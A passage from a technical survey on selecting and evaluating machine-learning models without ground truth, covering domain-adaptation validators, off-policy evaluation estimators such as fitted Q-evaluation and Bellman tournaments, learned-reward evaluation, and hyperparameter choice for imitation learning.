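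On OfficeHome, MPOT was the best of the seven methods when models were chosen using all the target labels. When they were chosen using soft neighborhood density, MPOT lost 30 points and came last. The same validator worked almost perfectly for BA3US on OfficeHome, but BA3US lost 17 points with it on VisDA. Salvador and colleagues found only one combination of a method and a label-free validator that worked reasonably well on both datasets, JUMBOT with soft neighborhood density, and even that lost 5 to 6 points.

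Soft neighborhood density did far better here than in the other two benchmarks. One likely reason is that it had an easier pool of candidates. Salvador and colleagues applied it to one method at a time, and for the three methods in the table they first discarded runs with low source accuracy. When they skipped that step for BA3US on a VisDA task, the accuracy of the chosen model fell from 39% to 1%. How well a validator does therefore depends on which bad candidates are in the pool.

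Their tuning may also explain part of the loss. To save computation, they chose hyperparameters on one task per dataset, with a single run for each setting, and reused them on the other tasks. One unlucky choice could therefore lower a method's average.

Choosing models with 100 random target labels came within about one point of choosing them with all the target labels in almost every case, although MPOT lost 4 points on OfficeHome. Salvador and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy such a model without testing it on some labelled target data.

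### Results from 2025 and 2026

Choosing models with target labels has remained common. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares against report their best accuracy as measured with those labels. In one test, it chooses its own models by the nuclear norm and still reports higher accuracy than they do.

Benchmarks have become broader. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) tests label-free selection on several kinds of data besides pictures. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) compares older validators with one that scores each model by its agreement with the whole pool's combined predictions. The agreement-based validator did much better than source accuracy on wildlife-camera pictures, and about as well when models were adapted from photographs to sketches.

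In the largest recent test, *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained over 80,000 models with ten algorithms to detect disease in brain scans, chest X-rays and eye images. The source and target images came from different hospitals, patient groups or types of scanner. They tested 13 validators on 11 pairs of source and target, using each validator to choose from the models of all ten algorithms together.

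The best available model averaged 84.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The model chosen by the best validator averaged 6.4 points lower. That gap is optimistically small, because Xiong and colleagues picked the best validator for each pair after seeing the true results. No validator was reliable throughout. On the same eye images, the nuclear norm had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.88 for one algorithm's checkpoints and −0.42 for another's.

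Choosing between algorithms was harder than choosing among one algorithm's checkpoints. On one pair of brain-scan datasets, source error had a correlation of 0.57 with accuracy among a single algorithm's checkpoints, but −0.04 among the top candidates from all the algorithms. MCC with ClassAMI, the most successful combination in the 2022 benchmark, lost 8 points on the same scans.

Some of the 6.4-point gap is probably luck, because Xiong and colleagues used the same target images to find the best available model and to score it. For brain scans, they had only about 100 images and over a thousand candidate models. The average gap was 7.3 points on brain scans and still 5.6 on X-rays and eye images, where the samples were much larger, so most of the gap seems to be real.

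A month earlier, the same group had proposed a better validator in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026). They used each of the 13 validators to pick one checkpoint from each of nine algorithms. They averaged the picked models' predictions to get a provisional label for every target image, then chose the checkpoint whose predictions agreed most with those labels. Over seven pairs of datasets, this reduced the average loss from 9.3 points with the best single validator to 6.4.

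The method beat each individual validator on five of the seven pairs. Like other methods that rely on agreement, it is vulnerable to shared mistakes, because an error made by most of the nominated models becomes part of the provisional labels. Its two-stage design did better than simpler versions, but that comparison used the true labels of the same seven pairs, so a test on new datasets would be more convincing.

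### What carries over to reward learning

Some of these problems also occur outside image classification. Any validator that works without ground truth can favour a degenerate candidate, such as a classifier that gives every picture the same features. The robot policies that stayed at rest yet had the lowest error on held-out demonstrations are a similar case. A quick test that removes obvious failures before the validator is used, like the source-accuracy filter, could help in both fields. For a robot, this test might check that the arm moves.

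Comparing methods is also likely to be harder than tuning one. Two learned rewards can differ in scale and zero point, so their values may not be comparable even when each ranks its own checkpoints well.

The size of these losses can't be assumed to be the same in reward learning. Most of these validators need either true labels for a source domain or a model that spreads its confidence over a short list of categories, and many reward learners have neither. A picture classifier is also applied to a fixed set of target pictures, while a policy's actions affect which situations come next. A validator that works on recorded situations may therefore be a poor guide to the ones a new policy will reach. Policies are also trained to score well on a learned reward, which makes them likely to exploit its errors.

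The audit also doesn't show how often reward-learning papers choose models with the true reward. Some do, including the robot studies described earlier, which report it openly. A comparable count would require reading the code behind a few dozen papers to find how each chose which checkpoint to keep.

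## Can logged data rank policies without running them?

A robot that reaches for a block from the left gets into positions that a robot reaching from the right never gets into, so recordings of one are a poor test of the other. Off-policy evaluation tries to correct for this difference when it uses data from one policy to estimate how well a new policy would perform.

The technique is central to offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed log and can't try anything out. Each entry in the log contains a state $s$ (the situation), an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. A complete run from start to finish is a trajectory. The policy that produced the log is the logging policy, $b$. The user wants to know the value of a new policy $\pi$, meaning the total reward it would collect on average:

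$$V(\pi) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1} r_t\Big]$$

$H$ is the number of steps, and the discount $\gamma \le 1$ gives later rewards less weight. The standard estimators all assume that the log contains the true reward.

### Reweighting whole trajectories

Importance sampling applies importance weights to trajectories. If the new policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to make the choices in a trajectory, that trajectory counts double. For $n$ trajectories with total rewards $R_i$, the estimate is

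$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right)R_i$$

An action has the same probability of leading to each outcome whichever policy takes it, so those probabilities cancel. The estimate is right on average if the logging policy has some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take, and if the user knows the logging policy's probability of taking each action. Many logs omit these action probabilities, so the user has to estimate them from the log. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that mixes machine learning with hand-coded business rules.

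Long tasks are the main difficulty. Suppose the logging policy picks between two actions at random at each of ten steps, while the new policy always makes the same choice in a given state. A logged trajectory matches the new policy at every step with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Matching trajectories get a weight of 1,024 and all others get zero. A log of 1,000 trajectories therefore has an effective sample size of about one.

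If the new policy's true success rate is 70%, the estimate from 1,000 trajectories can only be 0%, 102%, 205% and so on, in steps of about 102%, and it is 0% about half the time. The estimates would average 70% over many such logs, but the user has only one log.

A logging policy that resembles the new one helps when trajectories are short. If it takes the same action as the new policy 90% of the time, 35% of ten-step trajectories match the new policy's actions throughout, but at 100 steps only one in 38,000 does.

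A common refinement weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, so a reward at step three depends on three matching choices instead of ten. Another divides by the total weight, which keeps the estimate within the range of rewards in the log. But if only one trajectory matches, the estimate is just that trajectory's result. Motor commands are also a problem because two policies almost never choose exactly the same force. Fu and colleagues added a little random noise to deterministic policies so that they could compute the ratios.

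### Fitting a value function

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids these products of ratios by learning a Q-function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, under which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of what follows:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = E\big[r + \gamma\,Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\;\big|\;s,a\big]$$

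FQE starts with an arbitrary network $Q_0$ and repeatedly fits a new one to the right-hand side, using the logged rewards and next states:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{Q}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\,Q_k(s',\pi(s'))\big)^2$$

The estimated value of the policy is the average of $Q(s_1,\pi(s_1))$ over the starting states.

This lets FQE combine parts of different trajectories. Suppose the ten steps are quiz questions, each with two possible answers and a point for the correct one. In 1,000 logged quizzes, each of the 20 answers appears about 500 times. FQE can therefore estimate the value of each answer accurately, even if no logged quiz contains all ten of the new policy's answers.

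FQE would not have this advantage in a maze where ten left-or-right turns lead to 1,024 different rooms. The log would contain about one visit per room, so FQE would depend on its network generalising correctly from one room to another.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) assumes that the log covers the states and actions that the new policy reaches, and that the network can represent the values at each round of fitting. When the policy picks an action that is missing from the log, the network extrapolates a value, and the next round of fitting uses that value as a training target. Errors can also accumulate over rounds. If each round is off by up to $\varepsilon$, the final values can be off by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. FQE can give a stable estimate that is badly wrong, so its errors can be harder to notice than those of importance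 sampling, which gives visibly erratic results when little of the log matches the new policy.

### Correcting the fitted values

The doubly robust estimator starts from fitted values $\hat Q$ and uses importance weights to correct them. For a single decision, it is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat Q(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + \frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{b(a_i\mid s_i)}\big(r_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

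Suppose a log covers 1,000 patients who each received one of two treatments at random, with equal odds. The new policy always gives the second treatment, which works 70% of the time, but the fitted model predicts 60%. About 500 patients received that treatment, and each has a weight of 2 because the chance of receiving it was one half. On average, their success rate is 10 percentage points higher than predicted, so the correction raises the estimate from 60% to 70%.

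The estimate is right on average if either the probabilities or the fitted values are right. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to sequences of decisions by applying the correction backwards from the last step. With $\rho_t$ as the probability ratio at step $t$,

$$\hat V_t = \hat Q(s_t,\pi(s_t)) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

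This can be much less noisy than importance sampling, because the weights multiply only the errors in the fitted values. But the ratios still multiply along the trajectory. In the ten-step example, most logged trajectories depart from the new policy within two steps and have zero weight afterwards. Errors in the later fitted values then go uncorrected, except in the rare trajectory that matches the new policy at every step, where the weight reaches 1,024. Combining the ratios and the fitted values is unlikely to help if both are poor.

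### How well FQE ranked 256 policies

Paine and colleagues tested whether FQE could rank the 256 policies they had trained for each task. Voloshin, Le and colleagues had earlier compared a broad range of estimators in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and FQE had done surprisingly well on simpler problems. Paine and colleagues' tasks were all simulated and included basic control problems, a robot arm that saw objects through two small cameras, and a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom that had to cross gaps and run along corridors. They ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its true value, which they used only to score the rankings.

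The policies came from three algorithms. Behaviour cloning copies the actions in the log. Critic-regularised regression (CRR) also copies them, but favours those with high estimated values. D4PG chooses whichever actions get the highest values from its critic, the Q-function it learns during training, even if they are unlike anything in the log.

The simplest validator is the value each policy's own critic gives it. Paine and colleagues found that these values were nearly always too high, most of all for D4PG. On the humanoid tasks, the critics' values ranked D4PG's policies best, though those policies were actually the worst. D4PG trains its policy to choose actions its critic rates highly, including ones the critic overrates, so the critic's values are a poor measure of the policy's quality.

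Using FQE to fit a new Q-function for a fixed policy greatly reduced this inflation. On most tasks, the rank correlation with true value was above 0.9 among policies from behaviour cloning and among those from CRR. The best of the five top-ranked policies was often nearly as good as the best in the pool. But on the humanoid tasks, the correlation stayed low among D4PG policies and when policies from all three algorithms were ranked together.

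These results favour algorithms that stay close to the log, because their policies are easier to evaluate. But staying close is a disadvantage when the log contains mostly poor behaviour and a good policy would have to depart from it. The log in this study also suited FQE, since much of it came from agents that were still learning and it included both successes and failures.

### Two kinds of log, two different results

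Fu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, built a benchmark that varies the quality of the log. One half uses logs from learning agents and evaluates policies trained on those same logs. The other half, which is closer to practice, has logs that include random behaviour, human demonstrations and half-trained agents. Its policies were trained separately, so they often behave differently from anything in the log. Each task has 10 to 96 policies.

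The reported rank correlation was 0.69 in the first half and 0.25 in the second. If scores were roughly normal, choosing a policy by estimates with a correlation of 0.25 would gain only about a quarter of what oracle selection gains over a random pick. None of the estimators came close to oracle performance on any measure.

In the first half, FQE and learned simulators clearly beat methods based on importance weights. In the second half, FQE had the lowest error and the lowest regret when choosing a single policy, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ranked the full set of policies better. FQE greatly overestimated poor policies on some tasks, while on others a learned simulator gave all the policies similar values. Two implementations of FQE also performed differently on some tasks.

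Fu and colleagues also disclose that they used true policy values to tune one estimator in the benchmark. They set its learning rates and other hyperparameters using the true values on a cart-and-pole task, then kept those settings for every other task.

### Choosing settings for the evaluator

An evaluator such as FQE has its own hyperparameters, including network size, learning rate and stopping point. Paine and colleagues took default values from CRR and described choosing good values as an open problem. In *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Jiang (2021) call this a chicken-and-egg situation, because tuning the policies requires an evaluator that also needs tuning.

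The obvious solution is to hold out part of the log and check how well each candidate Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation there. For each entry, the user can compute the temporal-difference error, $Q(s,a) - r - \gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))$, and average its square. But when the same action can lead to different next states, this average measures two things at once:

$$\underbrace{E\big[(Q - r - \gamma Q')^2\big]}_{\text{squared TD error}} = \underbrace{E\big[(Q - \mathcal{B}Q)^2\big]}_{\text{squared Bellman error}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(r+\gamma Q'\mid s,a)\big]}_{\text{unpredictability of the next step}}$$

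Here $Q'$ is the value at the next step and $\mathcal{B}Q$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Only the Bellman error measures whether $Q$ is wrong, but the other term also differs between candidates.

In a game that starts with a coin toss, heads leads to a reward of 100 and tails to nothing, so the expected return is 50. The table compares the correct Q-function with a wrong one, without discounting.

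| | Value at start | Value after heads | Value after tails | Squared TD error | Squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidate | 50 | 100 | 0 | 1,250 | 0 |
| Wrong candidate | 60 | 80 | 30 | 650 | 337.5 |

The wrong candidate has a lower squared TD error because its values after heads and tails are closer together, so the coin toss adds less to the error. Measuring the Bellman error directly would require several independent outcomes from the same state and action, and most logs contain only one.

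Zhang and Jiang's solution builds on an earlier theoretical method called the batch value-function tournament. It compares candidates in pairs, putting log entries in the same group if each candidate gives them the same value after rounding. Within each group, it averages the reward plus the next value and measures how far the candidate's prediction is from that average. A candidate's score is its largest gap against any opponent, and the lowest score wins. In the coin game, all the starts form one group, so the heads and tails average out and the correct candidate scores zero.

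Rounding too finely leaves only one entry in each group, which reduces the method to the squared TD error, while rounding too coarsely puts unlike situations in the same group. Zhang and Jiang try several levels of rounding and keep the one with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no true values.

On five Atari games, the tournament chose policies about as well as FQE while using roughly a twentieth of the data. On simulated robots, the critics from training were so poor that no method consistently beat random ranking. Zhang and Jiang then ran FQE with several settings on each policy and used the tournament to choose among the resulting Q-functions. This matched or beat FQE with its best single setting. The most successful version had one remaining setting, which they tuned on one of the three robots.

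Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, replaced the grouping with a simpler score. For candidate $Q_i$, it is

$$\max_{k}\;\Big|\,E\big[\,Q_k(s,a)\,\big(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\big)\big]\Big|$$

The score averages the errors before removing their sign, so chance variation cancels. A plain average could also hide errors that are positive in some states and negative in others, so the method multiplies the errors by each candidate $Q_k$ to make such patterns easier to detect. In the coin game, the correct candidate scores 0 and the wrong one scores 375. In theory, halving the error takes four times as much data with this method and 16 times as much with the earlier tournament. Both guarantees assume that one candidate is correct or close to it.

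Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the score on 15 versions of a simulated one-legged robot that differed in gravity or in the level of random noise. They treated one version as the real world, logged 3,200 steps in it, and tried to pick the candidate that best predicted the value of various policies. Their method was the most reliable. Zhang and Jiang's tournament mostly performed like the squared TD error, perhaps because 3,200 steps were too few to form useful groups.

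In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) multiply the errors by differences between candidates and subtract a penalty to allow for the case where no candidate is correct. On the main robot tests, their method's average error in a policy's estimated value was 1.78, compared with 2.46 for the better version of Liu, Zhao and colleagues' method and 6.75 for the squared TD error.

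The results were much weaker on 220 settings that used policies from Fu and colleagues' benchmark, with 60 FQE candidates in each. Both tournament methods had an average error of about 0.6, where 1 is the full range of true policy values in an environment. Anyone who knew that range could guess its midpoint and never be off by more than 0.5. The selected evaluators were therefore too inaccurate to certify a policy, although they might still have ranked policies usefully. One likely reason for the difference is that the robot tests included the correct answer among the candidates, while all 60 FQE candidates may have been poor, and a tournament can't select a good evaluator if none is on the list.

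### Why selection can be as hard as evaluation

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, finding the best policy is no easier than measuring every policy's value. They do this by showing how to turn any selection method into an evaluation method.

Suppose someone has a reliable selection method and wants to know a policy's value, which lies between 0 and 100. They add a first step to the task with two options, one that gives a fixed reward of 50 and ends the task, and another that runs the policy. If the selector prefers the policy, its value is above 50, so they repeat the question with a reward of 75. Each answer halves the range, and seven answers narrow it to less than one point. If selection needed far less data than evaluation, this procedure would evaluate policies with less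 data than known results show evaluation needs.

For $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of logged trajectories needed in the worst case to choose a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best grows at least as fast as $A^{H-1}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound applies to any method that makes no further assumptions, so the horizon problem is not limited to importance sampling. With two actions, ten more steps multiply the bound by 1,024. Particular cases, such as the quiz, can require far fewer trajectories, and none are needed if all the policies are equally good.

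Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also propose a method that makes stronger assumptions but is easier to tune. It compares the candidate policies' Q-functions by their Bellman error, computed with $\gamma = 1$ and the best next action instead of the policy's own choice. For each candidate, a second network $g$ learns to predict the temporal-difference error $\delta = r + \max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$ from the state and action. The estimated Bellman error is the average of $2g\delta - g^2$. Because $\delta$ stays fixed while $g$ learns, fitting $g$ is ordinary supervised learning, and its size can be chosen using held-out log entries.

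The method needs a candidate whose values are close to those of an optimal policy, and a log that covers what an optimal policy would do. Without such a candidate, it can choose badly, because a Q-function can produce an optimal policy and still have a large Bellman error. For example, multiplying the optimal Q-function by 100 doesn't change which actions it ranks highest, so the policy is still optimal, but the Bellman error becomes enormous.

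On two small control problems, each with and without added randomness, the Bellman-error method needed less data than similar methods. Using FQE to shortlist ten policies, then picking the one with the lowest Bellman error, worked better than either step alone. But on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, neither FQE nor the Bellman-error method consistently beat a random choice. In one Breakout pool, the Bellman-error method favoured policies that had barely been trained, because their Q-values were small and so their errors were small too.

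This result for Atari is much worse than Zhang and Jiang's. The two studies used different learning algorithms, games and pools. Zhang and Jiang varied the network design and learning rate as well as the training time, which may have produced larger differences between policies. As with image classifiers, a good result on one pool is weak evidence of how the same validator will do on another.

### Evaluating with a learned reward

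Every estimator above includes the logged reward $r$. If a learned reward $\hat r$ takes its place, the estimate approaches the policy's value under $\hat r$ as the log grows. The total error then has two parts:

$$\hat V_{\hat r}(\pi) - V_r(\pi) = \underbrace{\big[\hat V_{\hat r}(\pi) - V_{\hat r}(\pi)\big]}_{\text{evaluation error}} + \underbrace{\big[V_{\hat r}(\pi) - V_r(\pi)\big]}_{\text{reward error}}$$

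More data, better coverage and a well-chosen evaluator reduce only the evaluation error.

Suppose a learned reward function rewards a robot for opening its gripper above the bin, but people want the block in the bin. Policy A opens the gripper there in 95% of attempts and delivers the block in 60%. Policy B opens it there in 85% and delivers the block in 80%. Even a perfect evaluator would rank A higher if it used the learned reward. If the log records where the block ended up, the evaluator can use block delivery instead and would rank B higher.

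Tournaments between evaluators have the same limit. A Q-function that exactly satisfies the Bellman equation for the gripper reward will win a tournament scored with that reward.

Evaluation with a learned reward can still identify policies that perform poorly even by that reward, without the expense or danger of running them. But validating the reward itself requires a log that contains true outcomes.

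### When logs contain true outcomes

Some logs record the outcome that matters. Hospital records show which patients died, and Tang and Wiens used such data for their sepsis policies. A warehouse system may record whether an item reached the right bin, and a software project usually records which changes passed its tests. But many logged outcomes are only substitutes for the true objective. Code can pass every test and still be wrong, and people click on headlines they later regret reading.

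When a log of true outcomes is available, the fair baseline for a reward learner is again a policy trained directly on them.

The horizon problem remains in logs of conversations with language models, even when the prompt is treated as the state and the whole response as one action, because the importance weight is still a product over the response's words. If a new model gives each word of a 200-word logged response 5% less probability than the old model did, the weight is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,500.

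*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) considers a company that has human ratings for an older model's responses but only an AI judge's ratings for a newer model's. The paper treats the human ratings as the truth. The doubly robust formula can use them to correct the judge's ratings, but in a simulation where the old and new responses differed greatly, it gave most human-rated responses weights close to zero, so the correction almost disappeared. The paper's method instead gives more weight to human-rated responses that are similar in meaning to the new model's, as measured by embeddings (numerical summaries of text). This method had the lowest error in the simulation.

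The method relies on the judge making similar mistakes on responses with similar embeddings. That may fail for technical answers, since a correct proof and one with a reversed inequality can have almost the same embedding. According to Xiang and colleagues, other recent work on aligning language models mainly uses such estimators to construct training objectives. If an objective uses a reward model's scores, reweighting cannot correct errors in those scores.

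Logged ratings can mislead even when each one is honest, because users often choose which model to use. Suppose 30% of users like short answers and rate a concise model 9 and a detailed one 5, while the other 70% rate them 4 and 7. If everyone uses their favourite, the logged averages are 9 for the concise model and 7 for the detailed one. If the company assigned models at random, the averages would be 5.5 and 6.4, and the detailed model would rank higher.

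Importance sampling can't correct for the preferences that influenced people's choices unless the log records them. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) show in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a small experiment with random assignment can correct for them if the company can also rerun each model on stored prompts. The experiment provides unbiased ratings, and the large log only reduces noise. Their proof covers single responses from models whose output depends on the user only through the prompt.

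The horizon problem applies in full to agents that take many actions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids probability ratios by training a simulator on logged runs and testing the new agent inside it, so the estimate depends on how accurately the simulator responds to actions the old agents rarely took. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applied off-policy evaluation to a health coach already in use, with objective outcomes and user satisfaction as rewards. Its sample was small, and the researchers had to reconstruct the old policy's probabilities because the system hadn't recorded them.

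## How can an imitation learner be tuned with demonstrations alone?

Off-policy evaluation needs logged rewards, which demonstrations usually lack. But demonstrations show how a competent person or program behaves, so a user can score each candidate by how closely it resembles the demonstrator. Hussenot and colleagues pointed out that tuning an imitation learner on the true reward is circular, and they trained more than 10,000 agents to test how well these similarity scores work.

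### Three ways to learn from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. A network takes each recorded state as input and learns to output the action the demonstrator took there. It never acts during training, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A small error can take it into a state that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make a bigger one.

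In adversarial imitation, the learner acts, and a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the demonstrator's. The discriminator outputs $D$, the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator, and a formula turns $D$ into a reward. Reinforcement learning uses this reward to train the learner to produce states and actions that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The reward keeps changing because the discriminator keeps training too.

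Hussenot and colleagues classify adversarial imitation as a form of inverse reinforcement learning because it recovers a reward from behaviour. They also tested another form, Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL), which computes its reward from the distance between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's, without a discriminator.

### Four substitutes for the true reward

Action error is the simplest substitute. The user shows the policy $\pi$ each recorded state $s_i$ and compares its action with the demonstrator's action $a_i$:

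$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \pi(s_i)-a_i\rVert^2$$

This needs no new trials, but it tests the policy only in states that the demonstrator reached.

State distance compares where the two end up. The user runs the policy, collects the states $x_i$ it visits, and measures their Wasserstein distance from the demonstrator's states $y_i$. For two samples of equal size, this is the average distance between paired states under the best possible pairing $\sigma$:

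$$W = \min_{\sigma}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-y_{\sigma(i)}\rVert$$

Suppose a demonstrator drives exactly along the centre of a lane. Policy A drifts 1 cm to the left at every step and never corrects, while policy B makes errors of 5 cm but always steers back. A's squared action error is 25 times smaller, but after 100 steps A is a metre off centre and B is still within 5 cm. Ranking the policies by state distance instead of action error correctly puts B first.

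Random network distillation measures how unfamiliar a state is. It starts with two networks with random weights. One stays fixed, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on the demonstrator's states. The trained network predicts well in familiar states and badly in unfamiliar ones, so its average error along the learner's trajectories shows how far the learner has strayed from the demonstrator's states. However, a robot that stands still in a familiar position would also have a low average error.

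The last substitute is the learned reward itself, added up over an episode. Behavioural cloning doesn't produce one.

### A hundred simulated practitioners

Hussenot and colleagues used nine simulated tasks. Five involve locomotion by robots such as the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. In the other four, from the Adroit suite, a robotic hand turns a pen, moves an object, opens a door or hammers a nail. The learners had 11 demonstrations for each locomotion task and 20 for each Adroit task, with five more held out for validation.

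For each algorithm and task, the researchers drew 100 random configurations and trained each with five random seeds, giving 500 agents. They then simulated 100 practitioners, 20 per seed. Each practitioner received 25 of the 100 configurations and used a substitute score to choose one. The practitioner's result was the true reward of the chosen policy, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator averages 1.

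State distance worked best for all three algorithms. Using it to choose both the algorithm and the settings produced agents that did about as well as the demonstrator on average in both suites. State distance was also useful for deciding when to stop training. Action error was less reliable, and it favoured behavioural cloning over better algorithms, probably because cloning minimises that error. Novelty worked well for locomotion but poorly on Adroit, where starting positions vary more. Scoring on held-out demonstrations was little better than scoring on the training ones, so Hussenot and colleagues suggest using all the demonstrations for training.

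The learned reward was a poor guide for choosing settings, usually worse than action error. Hussenot and colleagues suspect that PWIL's reward is inaccurate because it comes from a loose bound on the true distance. In adversarial imitation, the reward changes during training, so totals from different runs or moments aren't comparable. The formula that converts $D$ into a reward was also one of the settings being tuned, so equally good policies could get very different totals. Suppose three learners imitate so well that $D$ is 0.5 at each of 1,000 steps. The formula $-\ln(1-D)$ gives a total of 693, $\ln D$ gives −693, and $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ gives 0.

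These formulas can also reward something other than imitation. For example, $-\ln(1-D)$ is always positive, so a learner can increase its total reward just by making the episode last longer. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) found that this formula did much better than others in tasks where episodes vary in length, unless training corrected for early endings. This suggests much of the learning came from the reward for longer episodes.

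On Adroit, all three algorithms did far better when practitioners chose settings by the true reward than by any substitute. Some learners tuned on the true reward even beat their demonstrator. Hussenot and colleagues call this an artefact of selection, since the algorithms only try to copy the demonstrator and have no information about how to do better. Their transfer results suggest that selection is only part of the explanation. Behavioural cloning scored 1.24 on hammering with settings chosen by the hammering reward, and still averaged 1.10 with settings chosen on a locomotion task. Some of the advantage may be real, perhaps because a cloned policy averages out the demonstrator's occasional mistakes.

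### Borrowing settings from another task

A user could instead tune the algorithm on a task with a known reward and reuse the settings. Hussenot and colleagues tested this for every pair of tasks. Adversarial imitation scored 1.04 on door opening with settings chosen on that task, but 0.08 with settings chosen on Hopper. The table shows their average scores over the four Adroit tasks, grouped by where the settings came from.

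| Algorithm | Same task | Another Adroit task | A locomotion task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial imitation | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| PWIL | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation look equally good when their settings are chosen using the true reward. A user who instead borrows settings from a locomotion task would do far better with cloning.

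Transfer doesn't work equally well in both directions. Cloning settings chosen on Ant scored 1.01 on door opening, but settings chosen on door opening scored 0.43 on Ant. (Hussenot and colleagues describe the asymmetry the other way round in their text, but their table shows this direction.)

Choosing settings by their average score on several tasks improved transfer. But choosing them by state distance on the new task worked better than transferring them from all the other tasks in the same suite. With transfer, though, the user doesn't have to train dozens of candidates on the new task.

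### When a close imitator is a bad choice

Hussenot and colleagues used expert demonstrations. If the demonstrator is a novice, state distance favours policies that reproduce the novice's mistakes. Hussenot and colleagues leave open how to handle imperfect demonstrations, camera images, and tasks where the learner can't see everything that matters.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows how badly imitation can fail when the demonstrator knows more than the learner. In a four-door version of its example, the first door needs a code and hides a prize of 1. Of the other three, one hides a prize of 2 and two carry a penalty of 2. The larger prize moves each time. A demonstrator who knows where it is always opens the right door. A learner who doesn't know can only copy this by opening one of the three at random, which earns −2/3 on average.

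If the recorded states show only which door opened, the random learner matches the demonstrator's states exactly, so its state distance is perfect. A learner that worked out the code would earn a reward of 1 every time but look like a poor imitator.

State distance also depends on how the user measures the difference between two states. Hussenot and colleagues scaled each coordinate to have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a state has 37 coordinates for a robot arm and three for a block. A policy that moves the arm perfectly but drops the block, leaving each block coordinate off by one standard deviation, has a distance of √3, or about 1.73. A policy that delivers the block with every arm coordinate off by 0.3 standard deviations has a larger distance of √(37 × 0.09), or about 1.82, even though it succeeds. The problem is worse with camera images, because a moving shadow can change more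 pixels than a dropped block.

*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* found no clear relation between closeness to the expert and reward on a task that involved fitting a part with four holes onto four pegs. The three algorithms with the highest rewards were also the furthest from the expert in Wasserstein distance, computed from states and actions together. But the paper compared only six policies on one task, and all six had similar rewards and had been chosen using the true reward. Distance may be good at eliminating bad configurations but unable to rank good ones.

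### How recent papers choose their settings

Several recent papers still rely on the true reward. *SynIL* (Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues, 2026) rewards the learner using a score for well-coordinated movement. Standing still counts as well coordinated, so the score includes a term for the amount of movement. Tanaka and colleagues tuned that term's weight by hand to get the highest correlation between the score and the true reward. They acknowledge that the procedure is therefore not fully reward-free, but note that the same value worked across different simulated robots.

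*Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) picks two loss weights from results on one Hopper dataset and uses them for every task. A user could follow this procedure, although Hopper was the worst source of settings for adversarial imitation in Hussenot and colleagues' tests. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) lists different settings for different tasks. For hammering, one weight changes from 0.2 to 0.6 depending on the type of unlabelled data. Someone with a new task would need a rule for choosing these values.

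*Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) is a better example because it reports results both with and without the true reward as the selection criterion. Without the true reward, the adversarial methods' rewards varied widely. These papers show that oracle selection continued after Hussenot and colleagues' warning, but they are too few to show how common each practice is.

### Newer scores for robot policies

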